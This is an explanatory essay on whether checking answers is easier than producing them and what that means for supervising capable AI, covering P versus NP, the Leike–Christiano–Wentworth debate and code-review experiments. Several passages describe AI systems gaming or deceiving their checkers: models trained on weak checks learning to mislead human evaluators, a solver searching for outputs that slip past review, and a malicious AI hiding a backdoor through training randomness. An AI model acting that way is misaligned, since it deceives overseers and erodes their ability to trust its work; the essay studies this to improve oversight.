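# Does the ease of checking code and simple tasks carry over to tasks humans cannot do unaided?

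## What does it mean to check an answer you could not have found?

Checking an answer means deciding whether it meets the requirements of a task. For many tasks this takes far less work than finding the answer, and people routinely accept or reject things they could not have produced. Proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors depend on this difference in effort. A completed Sudoku and a short computer program show where the difference comes from.

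To solve a Sudoku, a person must fill in a partly completed nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. That usually means trying a digit, following its consequences, and backing up after reaching a contradiction. Someone checking a completed grid only has to scan the 27 rows, columns and boxes for missing or repeated digits and compare the grid with the printed clues. This takes the same work for a hard puzzle as for an easy one.

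Suppose a programmer writes a ten-line function, a small piece of a program, that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order. The programmer has to devise a procedure, such as taking the numbers one at a time and moving each left past the larger ones, and get every detail of the loop right. A checker can run the function on a list and look at the output. The output is correct if each number is at least as large as the one before it and the list contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of a million numbers, confirming the order takes 999,999 comparisons, while producing it with this procedure can take half a trillion.

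The function is still harder to check than the grid. The Sudoku checker has seen the whole answer, but the tester has seen only what the function does with a few lists, and it must work on every possible list. A function that drops repeated numbers passes every test in which no number repeats. To rule out such faults, the tester has to read the ten lines and reason about them, which takes much the same skill as writing them.

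The person or AI system that produces an answer, program, proof or plan is the *solver*, and the person or procedure that decides whether to accept it is the *checker*. The *specification* is the set of requirements, exact or informal, that a correct output must meet. For the sorting function, it consists of the two conditions on the output. Without the second, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. Researchers measure a checker on tasks for which they already know the correct answer, the *ground truth*, and compare the checker's verdicts with it. A *false approval* is a checker's acceptance of a wrong output. Checkers also reject correct outputs, but that mistake often leads only to a second check, whereas a false approval lets the error through.

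### What P versus NP says about finding and checking

Computer scientists study the gap between finding an answer and checking one as the P versus NP problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of choosing one hundred of four hundred students for a dormitory when the Dean has listed pairs who cannot both be chosen. A checker can test a proposed hundred by comparing its 4,950 pairs with the Dean's list. But there are about 10<sup>96</sup> possible selections, and nobody knows a method that finds a valid one quickly in every case.

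NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one ("is there an acceptable hundred?") for which a quick procedure can confirm a proposed solution. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a quick procedure can answer without a proposed solution. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official statement of the problem, defines a procedure as quick if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, in the length *n* of the input. Doubling the input length from 50 to 100 multiplies the work by four for a method that needs *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but by about a quadrillion for one that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Everything in P is also in NP, because a procedure that can answer the question alone doesn't need a proposed solution. Whether everything in NP is also in P is an open question.

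Most specialists think that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that remain quick to check as the problems grow, while no method of finding those solutions remains quick. Gasarch (2019), in *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now*, reported the views of 124 respondents. About 80% expected P to differ from NP, as did 99% of those who, in Gasarch's judgement, had thought about it a lot. The problem was still open in late November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

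That result is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns rates of growth. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP puzzle about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave a method whose running time grows more slowly. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the news lowered his confidence that P differs from NP only from 97% to 95%, and that a later result raised it to 96%. The refutations also did not make any actual puzzle easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version still tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

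Conversely, a problem can be hard in theory but solvable in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. Fortnow thinks AI is already delivering most of the benefits of the looser idea.

A more basic limit of the theory for supervising AI is that NP contains, by definition, only problems with an exact specification and a quick check. A proof that P differs from NP would therefore not show that a business plan, a medical theory or an argument for a system's safety can be checked quickly. Even for problems in NP, a quick check is guaranteed only when the answer is "yes". One acceptable list of students proves that such a list exists, but there may be no comparably short proof when none exists.

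### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who remarks that checking is easier than solving may mean any of three things:

- checking a task costs less than solving it;
- checking it is easy;
- a checker who could not solve it can still check it reliably.

All three claims hold for a completed Sudoku, so it is a poor guide to cases where only some of them do. A referee may need a year to check a proof that took its author twenty, so checking can take less work than solving and still be hard. Checking the sum of 17 and 25 is easy, but adding them is just as easy. Checking does not always take less work than solving, and how generally it does is disputed.

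The claim about ability matters most for supervision, and it does not follow from the other two. In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics teaching in the age of generative AI, Osano (2026) divides checks into bounded and unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little work and without reconstructing it. Suppose a solver reports that the vector (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), meaning that the matrix stretches the vector without turning it. Multiplying the matrix by the vector gives (3, 3), which is three times the original vector, so the answer is correct. A student who doesn't know how to find eigenvectors can do that multiplication.

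An unbounded check has no such procedure. Osano's examples include deciding whether exponential growth or growth that levels off better describes a population, and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. These judgements take roughly as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Osano cites 2003 research by Selden and Selden, in which undergraduates judging purported proofs could do poorly and tended to rely on format, symbols and apparent authority.

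So a checker who "could not have found" the answer still needs some competence. The eigenvector case works because the checking procedure requires a different and more common skill than finding the answer, and because it catches every wrong answer, however persuasive. Without such a procedure, an easy check gives little assurance, since a quick glance at a proof is also easy but can miss errors.

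### Three levels of difficulty

For some tasks, a checker lacks only the time and patience to do the work unaided, that is, without help from an AI system or from a tool that does the substance of the work. The questions in BrowseComp, a test of AI systems' ability to find things on the web, are examples. Answering one often means going through hundreds of websites, according to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, but a checker can often use a direct search to see whether a proposed answer fits the question. A checker who doubts the verdict can still fall back on doing the task.

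Other tasks are open only to experts. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that certain hypothetical objects in number theory, Landau–Siegel zeros, do not exist. The mathematician Bryce Kerr then cut the proof to six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford got it down to five, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). The same report says that an expert can verify the five pages in a few hours, although number theorists had missed the argument for decades. Experts could therefore check a proof they had failed to find, and checking it was far easier than finding it. A lay reader could not find, shorten or check the proof, even with unlimited spare time.

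Other tasks are ones that no human can currently do unaided. Nobody had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, until OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, said that nobody could read the paper without AI help (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Length alone can also make a proof impossible to read unaided. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November runs to 17.4 million lines of code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

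The boundary of this last group is uncertain, since nobody can show that a human would never have succeeded. The five-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros looks, in hindsight, like something a person might have found. Measuring how often a checker approves wrong answers is also harder for this group, because someone has to know which answers are correct. Experimenters can test checkers on tasks within human reach by giving novices problems that experts have already solved. For tasks beyond every human, they have no answer key, so they must either establish the answer in some independent way or extrapolate from easier tasks.

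### Why the question matters for AI

Training AI systems and using them both depend on someone's judgement that an output is good. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is therefore proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five requirements for verifiability: agreement on what a good solution is, a check that takes seconds, the capacity to check many solutions at once, a score that closely tracks real quality, and a way to rank solutions. Its example is fitting eleven identical hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, a type of problem that Google's system AlphaEvolve works on by generating and checking a huge number of guesses.

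Tasks with those properties suit training well. On other tasks, the checker's weaknesses shape what the system learns, because a wrong output that the checker approves earns the same reward as a right one. If a checker regularly accepts confident but mistaken arguments, training will produce more of them.

After training, somebody still has to decide whether to run the program, publish the theorem or follow the plan. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, points out that an unreliable solver does little harm if each answer is easy to check. Osano worries about the popular division of labour in which AI generates and humans verify, because it assumes that humans are able to verify, and routine reliance on AI may erode the competence they need to do so. In research mathematics, people already accept results on grounds other than human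 checking. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 that VP differs from VNP, the counterpart of P versus NP for calculations with polynomials. Days later, 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that no mathematician had yet gone through Anthropic's whole proof by hand. The result rested on a version of the proof that a computer could check.

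Computer checking is one of several things that can stand in for a checker's missing ability:

- A *certificate* is extra material supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm it with much less work than solving, as certain short records do for the claim that a very large number is prime.
- A *formal proof* spells out every step so that a computer can test it against fixed rules of logic, though Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that the theorem in the code may differ from the one its authors intended.
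- Independent checks by several people or systems can catch what one of them misses, provided they do not all tend to miss the same things.
- Peer review puts the work before other specialists, who may be able to find fault with it even if they could not have produced it.
- Results in the world can settle the matter without anyone's understanding the answer, but they may come late: it would take years to learn whether a new diet benefits the general population.

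## Is checking easier than solving in general?

AI safety researchers have argued for years over whether checking takes less effort than solving across most kinds of work. The answer matters for a plan in which AI systems would do most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and humans would judge the results. The plan makes sense only if checking takes little effort, since otherwise the humans might as well do the research. Humans must also judge the work correctly, possibly including work they could not have done. The two sides often argue about effort, even though their conclusions depend on whether humans are able to judge the work correctly.

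### Leike's case

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended the plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Most computer scientists expect P to differ from NP, and for many practical problems, such as searching for proofs, the known methods for checking a solution are much faster than those for finding one. Football spectators can see who is winning, though few of them could play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the hours the staff work, and if they couldn't, they would promote and dismiss people more or less at random.

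All of these examples support the claim that checking takes less effort than solving. Some also support the claim that people can check what they can't do, since a spectator who can't play still names the right winner. But football has a scoreboard, and a game that spectators couldn't follow would hardly have become a spectator sport. The employer example shows that firms have to judge work with little effort, but Leike does not claim that they judge it very accurately. Leike also mentions nutritional supplements, which buyers can't judge. A supplement may lack the ingredients on its label, finding out takes laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market.

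Academic research is closer to the work that Leike wants to delegate. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, separate committees reviewed the same papers and reached the same decision 77% of the time. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual share, they would have agreed on 62.5% of them. The reviews therefore carried some information, and Leike estimates that a paper's reviews take about 12 hours in total, while writing the paper takes at least 1,000. However, agreement does not show that the committees were right, because both can miss the same error.

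Leike accepts that none of this proves the principle for alignment research, but he considers it strong evidence. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This argument shows that having humans do the research would not avoid the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the principle holds.

Leike gives examples where checking is harder than solving. Signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that a file contains one. Two of the essay's other caveats matter more for supervision. First, outputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For instance, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden behaviour in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer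 who had never heard of the trick would see nothing wrong with the code. Second, Leike allows that when code is too risky to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

### Christiano's examples from research and development

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has claimed more broadly that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every area of research and development. Asked for examples, Christiano said that recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and that even a mediocre researcher can recognise important new ideas without being able to produce them. Confirming that general relativity explains the known observations is easier than inventing the theory. Telling whether a company has built a good graphics chip or quantum computer is easier than building one. Christiano thinks the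 same of philosophy and forecasting, particularly if the person making the argument or forecast has to justify it convincingly.

Many of these examples come with conditions. Christiano's software checker can use the program, get a clear account of what the programmer did and why, and ask for good tests. The reader of a machine learning paper may need other teams' replications or a look at the code. The buyer of a quantum computer can run experiments on it. Much of the checker's ability to judge the work comes from a cooperative solver or from trying things out, so checking is harder with only the finished product.

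John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that in most fields recognising expertise takes expertise, because much of the difficulty is knowing what to ask. Someone who can't program can see that software runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand it or change it later. Christiano's mediocre researcher already knows what to ask, so that example supports the claim about ability only for checkers who have most of the solver's training.

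### A program that halts

Wentworth disputes that checking is generally easier than solving in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth argues that people who believe this are thinking of problems in NP, a class that contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Those problems support only the narrower claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Wentworth suspects that everyday experience has the same bias, because people tend to outsource the work whose results they can judge.

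The counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word and stops. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The standard proof supposes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. A programmer could use the procedure to build a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary first runs the procedure to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of the procedure's result. That result is therefore wrong, so the procedure can't exist. Running a program and waiting does not help, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

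This refutes the claim that checking is easier than solving for every task. The solver needs only one halting program and can choose a simple one, whereas the checker must handle any program it is given. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a more practical example: multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who sees only the product may find it very hard to establish that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy if the solver also supplies the factors. Another commenter objected that Wentworth's solver likewise supplied no proof that the program halts, and that a checker could require one.

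Christiano replied that a checker need not classify every program. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough would require very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone might submit a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. The checker can't tell whether the program halts, so it rejects the program and asks for another. An honest solver can easily supply one that has no loops.

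A checker who follows this rule will reject some good programs, but won't approve bad ones as long as they always recognise when a case is unclear.

### A solver that searches for what slips past

Wentworth answered that this proviso fails when the solver is looking for outputs that will pass. Such a solver submits programs that look fine but are not, so the checker sees no reason to ask again.

Repeated attempts can help a solver get a wrong answer past a checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker catches 95% of wrong outputs, and that a solver with no right answer submits fifty different wrong ones. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. Training on the checker's verdicts is the same kind of search on a much larger scale, since each approval makes similar outputs more common. Experiments are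 needed to measure how strong the effect is with real checkers.

Wentworth had made a related argument about alignment proposals in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 post by Leike. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good proposals to a human reviewer, but far fewer would also be good, because each further complicated requirement cuts the number enormously. Another participant gave illustrative numbers. If 2<sup>200</sup> documents look promising and 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, a promising document picked at random has less than a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of being correct. The participant guessed that 2<sup>150</sup> documents might still look promising after an expert had studied them for five years, which would leave about a quadrillion persuasive documents for every correct one.

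Christiano objected that the same counting argument would apply to human authors, yet their persuasive work is not almost all wrong. The argument also gives much the same answer however skilled the reviewer is, which suggests that it leaves out what matters. Real authors do not pick at random from all the proposals that would persuade a reviewer. Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own reasoning and trust the process that produced a proposal, and that an AI system could more easily fake a line of reasoning for human readers. The counting argument is a fair warning about a system that training selects only for looking good, but it does not show how much a given training method also favours being right. One participant pointed out that a system trained to imitate existing human research, instead of to win approval, would face less pressure to look good.

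Christiano conceded that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he expects good work to soon become easier when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics who look for holes. He sees a very large gap between recognising and producing good work in mathematics, a small one in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements, and one somewhere in between in alignment research. In a talk on automating alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise said that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

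### Finding a flaw and confirming one

Critics help because confirming a flaw takes much less work than finding it. Christiano grants that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, since an attacker can hide one in a single place and a defender has to search everywhere. But checking a claim that a particular line contains a hole is usually easy. Leike (2023) bases the supervision plan in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* on this difference. One AI system writes a large program, a second points to a line and an input that makes it fail, and a human confirms the fault, even though the human could not have written the program or found all of its bugs.

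A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that confirming and repairing faults one by one does not show that none remain. When the second system stops reporting faults, the human has to decide whether the program is sound or the system has missed something, and has no single claim to check.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about whether there are flaws that a checker can't recognise even after someone points them out. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that people can still learn about flaws in software, because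 someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. That is a good answer for security holes, but the contest is weaker evidence about a solver more capable than any human, because people wrote all the entries.

### Bought goods and contracted code

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of the disagreement to everyday experience. Wentworth expects that careful research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would reveal faults that the buyer missed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers miss. For example, a portable air conditioner with a single hose pumps indoor air outside, and warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A badly placed desk and screen hold the neck at an awkward angle, but the soreness comes hours later and the user may never connect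 it with the desk. Wentworth expects delegated alignment work to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it do not know what to pay attention to.

One commenter, who shares Christiano's view, replied that this was an argument against a claim nobody had made. The commenter said the question was whether checking is easier than solving, and that hidden faults in a refrigerator would be evidence against this only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing the faults. Another pointed out that buyers can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A third denied that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and gave hiring as an example of something he considers hard to judge.

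The reply about refrigerators successfully defends the claim that checking takes less effort than solving. A buyer who missed a desk's fault in the shop would probably repeat it when designing a desk, out of the same ignorance. But the household examples still count against the claim that checking is easy, and especially against the claim that someone who could not solve a task can reliably check a solution. The watertight bottle does not answer this objection, because it shows only that buyers can check the properties they think of.

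Contracted code may also be a counterexample to the claim that checking takes less work than solving. Suppose a client receives a large program from a contractor and wants to know that it does what they need and has no security holes. Tools can prove that a program meets an exact specification, but Wentworth contends that in practice writing such a specification takes at least as much work as writing the program. Another participant explained that checking code can take more work than writing it because a programmer can keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to understand whatever methods the programmer chose.

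How checking compares with solving also depends on what the reviewer is trying to find out. Another commenter reported being able to review a colleague's finished change much faster than writing it, but said that judging whether it was the right feature to build required knowing the plan for the whole project, and that judging whether the company was heading in the right direction was harder still. Wentworth's most extreme example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values. No amount of computing power would settle that choice, because nobody can write down what a correct answer would be.

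### Why "easier" does not yield "reliable"

Checking can take less work than solving and still be unreliable, because reliability depends on how often wrong outputs pass. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Reading the proof took far less work than devising it, but mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, and many of the readers were experts.

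At very high standards, checking can be no harder than solving and still be too hard for anyone to do well enough. Wentworth remarked that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers need not catch every problem, and that if missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. Both remarks can be true.

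A check needs to be more reliable when a false approval would do more harm. Christiano argues that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat, as with fraud. That is reasonable where a loss is bearable and the threat of exposure deters the next attempt. Wentworth, however, is considering systems so powerful that one failure could be fatal. If survival depends on even one property that is hard to check, such as the system's honesty toward its developers, then successfully checking its other properties does not make it safe to rely on.

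In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike distinguished two versions of the principle that checking is easier than solving. On the strong version, humans would accept no bad alignment proposals. Rejecting some good ones would be acceptable, because the AI system can always produce more. Leike thought this version unlikely, but if it were true, training on human approval might be enough. On the weaker version, humans with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Leike was fairly optimistic that this would allow people to supervise research beyond human ability. But the weaker version only compares the two abilities, so it doesn't limit how many bad proposals people would accept.

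### Leike's position in 2026

Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Alignment is not solved*. Leike was more optimistic than before, mainly because fairly simple changes to training had made AI models behave much better in automated tests. The essay relies on researchers having found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and on a more modest goal, already part of the 2022 plan, of building an AI system about as good at alignment research as its human supervisors. Leike argues that the supervisors will be able to read and understand the system's work because it lies in their own field. The essay does not appeal to the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

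Such checkers could do the work themselves, given time. The argument therefore postpones the question of whether people can check work they couldn't do themselves. It leaves the automated researcher to work out how to align systems beyond human understanding, a problem Leike calls unsolved. The essay also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, although Leike's team focused its research for much of 2025 on supervising stronger systems on such tasks.

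Leike said alignment work was still "on easy mode" at the time, because people could read and understand what the models produced. Once they no longer could, Leike expected training to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike called this the hard problem of alignment, which people need to solve to succeed at building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

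## How reliably do people find errors in programs?

Experiments since the 1970s show that programmers miss many of the faults in short programs, even though the text fits on a few pages, the checker can run it, and many programmers could write something similar. More recent work shows that they miss more when the program comes from an AI system that was rewarded in training for passing checks like theirs.

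### The early experiments

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, gave 59 experienced programmers a text-formatting program of 63 statements that contained 15 known faults. Some tested it from the specification alone, some also had the code, and others inspected it by hand in teams of three. The testers had no time limit and stopped when they believed they had found everything. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, report that the participants found a third of the faults on average and that none of the three approaches did significantly better than the others. The participants mostly tried ordinary inputs and overlooked many failures that were visible in their own test output. Pooling the findings of two people who had tested separately gave the best results.

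A 1976 experiment by Hetzel, which Lott and Rombach also describe, had a similar result. Its 39 participants noticed only about half of the failures that showed up in their tests, and the best did two to three times as well as the worst.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared testing with a demanding way of reading code. The reader works out what each small block does, combines these descriptions into one of the whole program, and compares that with the specification. Thirty-two professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation each read one short program this way and tested two others. Reading exposed 16 percentage points more of a program's faults than testing did, although the code had no comments and the professionals were more used to testing. They still found only about half of the faults on average. Those who tested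 from the specification alone were the worst at estimating what share of the faults they had found.

A checker who only has to accept or reject a program has an easier task than these figures suggest, because finding one fault is enough to reject it. If each of Myers's 15 faults had an independent one-in-three chance of being found, a tester would find at least one 99.8% of the time, but all 15 only about once in 14 million attempts. If the program had only one such fault, the tester would approve it two times out of three. Programmers can therefore be good at rejecting programs full of faults but poor at telling whether a nearly correct program has any, and as a solver improves, more of its wrong programs will be nearly correct.

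### Ten minutes per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approve wrong programs, and how training a model on a stand-in for human approval changes that rate. They recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Each student received a difficult programming problem from a benchmark and an AI-written solution, and had ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers judged correctness using the benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem.

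The researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train on, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, the students had relied heavily on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average and avoiding complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark for that problem. They defined the simplest tests as those that the largest number of the model's programs had passed before this training began. The substitute agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

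After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate of false approvals rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the programs had changed in ways that made those tests less useful. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though training had not used the students' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote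 but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of them. The wrong programs were also more tangled, so students who couldn't follow the code relied on testing even more.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of tests. Its programs were correct more often, and its wrong programs misled the students far less often. So the weak check caused the harm, and reinforcement learning with a better check improved the programs. The model trained with the weak check is a small-scale case of Wentworth's solver, which searches for whatever will get past the checker, and it could mislead the students without any intent to deceive.

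The same study included a reading task, where the checker has no code to run. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too many to read carefully in that time, so the evaluators had to rely on the argument and its quotations. The researchers trained the model in two ways. One rewarded answers that chatbot users would probably prefer, and the other rewarded arguments that would probably persuade people judging answers to such questions.

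| Task | What the training rewarded | Error rate before and after | False approvals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading questions | Predicted verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

In the last row, the evaluators did worse than random guessing after the model was trained. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. The evaluators did worse on the reading questions than the students did on programs, both before and after training. The groups had different members, time limits and material,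 so the comparison does not show how much running the code helped.

Wen and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards, had only ten programming evaluators, and set strict time limits. Some of the students could perhaps have solved the problems themselves given an afternoon, so their errors are evidence about hurried checking rather than about tasks beyond people's ability.

### Fifty minutes per program

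McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied reviewers with more time and experience. These were contractors whom OpenAI paid to assess ChatGPT's answers for use in training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. Contractors had first planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer ought to find.

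Two AI models, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. CriticGPT is a relative of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained to write critiques of code. The contractors had tried to plant bugs that a model critic missed at least some of the time, so the selection of bugs did not favour the models. The most important reason McAleese and colleagues gave for the difference was that the reviewers made fewer comments. The other main reasons were that the reviewers sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and that some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

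Lack of knowledge matters most for tasks beyond the checker's ability, because more time doesn't necessarily fix it. A reviewer who has never used a library may not notice that a call passes its arguments in the wrong order. Checking the manual would reveal the mistake, but the reviewer first has to suspect that line.

The models also reported bugs that did not exist, and raised trivial complaints, much more often than the reviewers did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. These human and machine teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This supports Leike's suggestion that a person can confirm a fault that an AI system has pointed out, even one the person would have missed. But the teams still reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than reviewers working alone did, so people accepted some of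 the model's mistakes.

The code in this experiment was short and fitted in a single block, so McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that arise from interactions between many distant lines, which are harder to point to and explain. They also scored written critiques instead of verdicts, so their study does not give a false approval rate to compare with Wen and colleagues' figures. Much stronger systems have since replaced GPT-4, and the models' lead over human reviewers on short code has probably grown.

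### What makes a program checkable

Programs have several properties that help a checker, and the experiments above show how far each one goes.

- A program runs. A checker can observe what it does without following how it does it, as the students did when they could not understand the code.
- Tests are cheap and repeatable. Once a programmer has written a test, a computer can repeat it after every change at almost no cost.
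- Errors are often local. A fault may sit in one line, where a reviewer can confirm and repair it without rewriting the rest.
- People can often state what they want. "Sort these numbers" has an exact meaning, and a checker can compare the output with it.

A study of 917 students on an introductory programming course shows the advantage of local errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) let the students ask an AI model for code, then swapped each correct solution for a version with a small planted bug. The students were more likely to edit the code directly and to succeed on their next attempt than when the code had failed because of a problem with their request. However, they had seen the output of a failed test, so they knew something was wrong and had a symptom to trace, unlike someone reviewing code that appears to work.

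Mistakes about what the code is meant to do are harder to see. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire in which 34 software practitioners and researchers said which faults in AI-written code gave them trouble. The respondents found syntax errors the easiest to fix. They had more difficulty diagnosing misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and neglected special cases. In all three cases, the program may run smoothly but do the wrong thing, and the code alone doesn't show what it should have done.

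AI reviewers have the same difficulty. In a small experiment, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gave the model Claude five Python functions, each with a textbook bug such as a loop that stops one step too early. Claude found all five every time. In a further test, finding the bugs required knowledge of the field in which the function would be used, and the models had no specification. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In each of one set of five runs, the reviewer questioned a harmless-looking assumption about sorting but declared the function correct.

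Checking is therefore easier when the program's intent is stated, but somebody has to state it correctly. A specification for a sorting function takes a sentence or two, whereas one for payroll software has to cover tax rules, unpaid leave, people who change jobs mid-month, and cases its author never thought of.

### What a clean test run is worth

If a program fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, the chance that it passes *n* tests on randomly chosen inputs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. A program with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass all 3,000 tests, so a tester who sees them all pass can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For other numbers of tests, the 95% confidence bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

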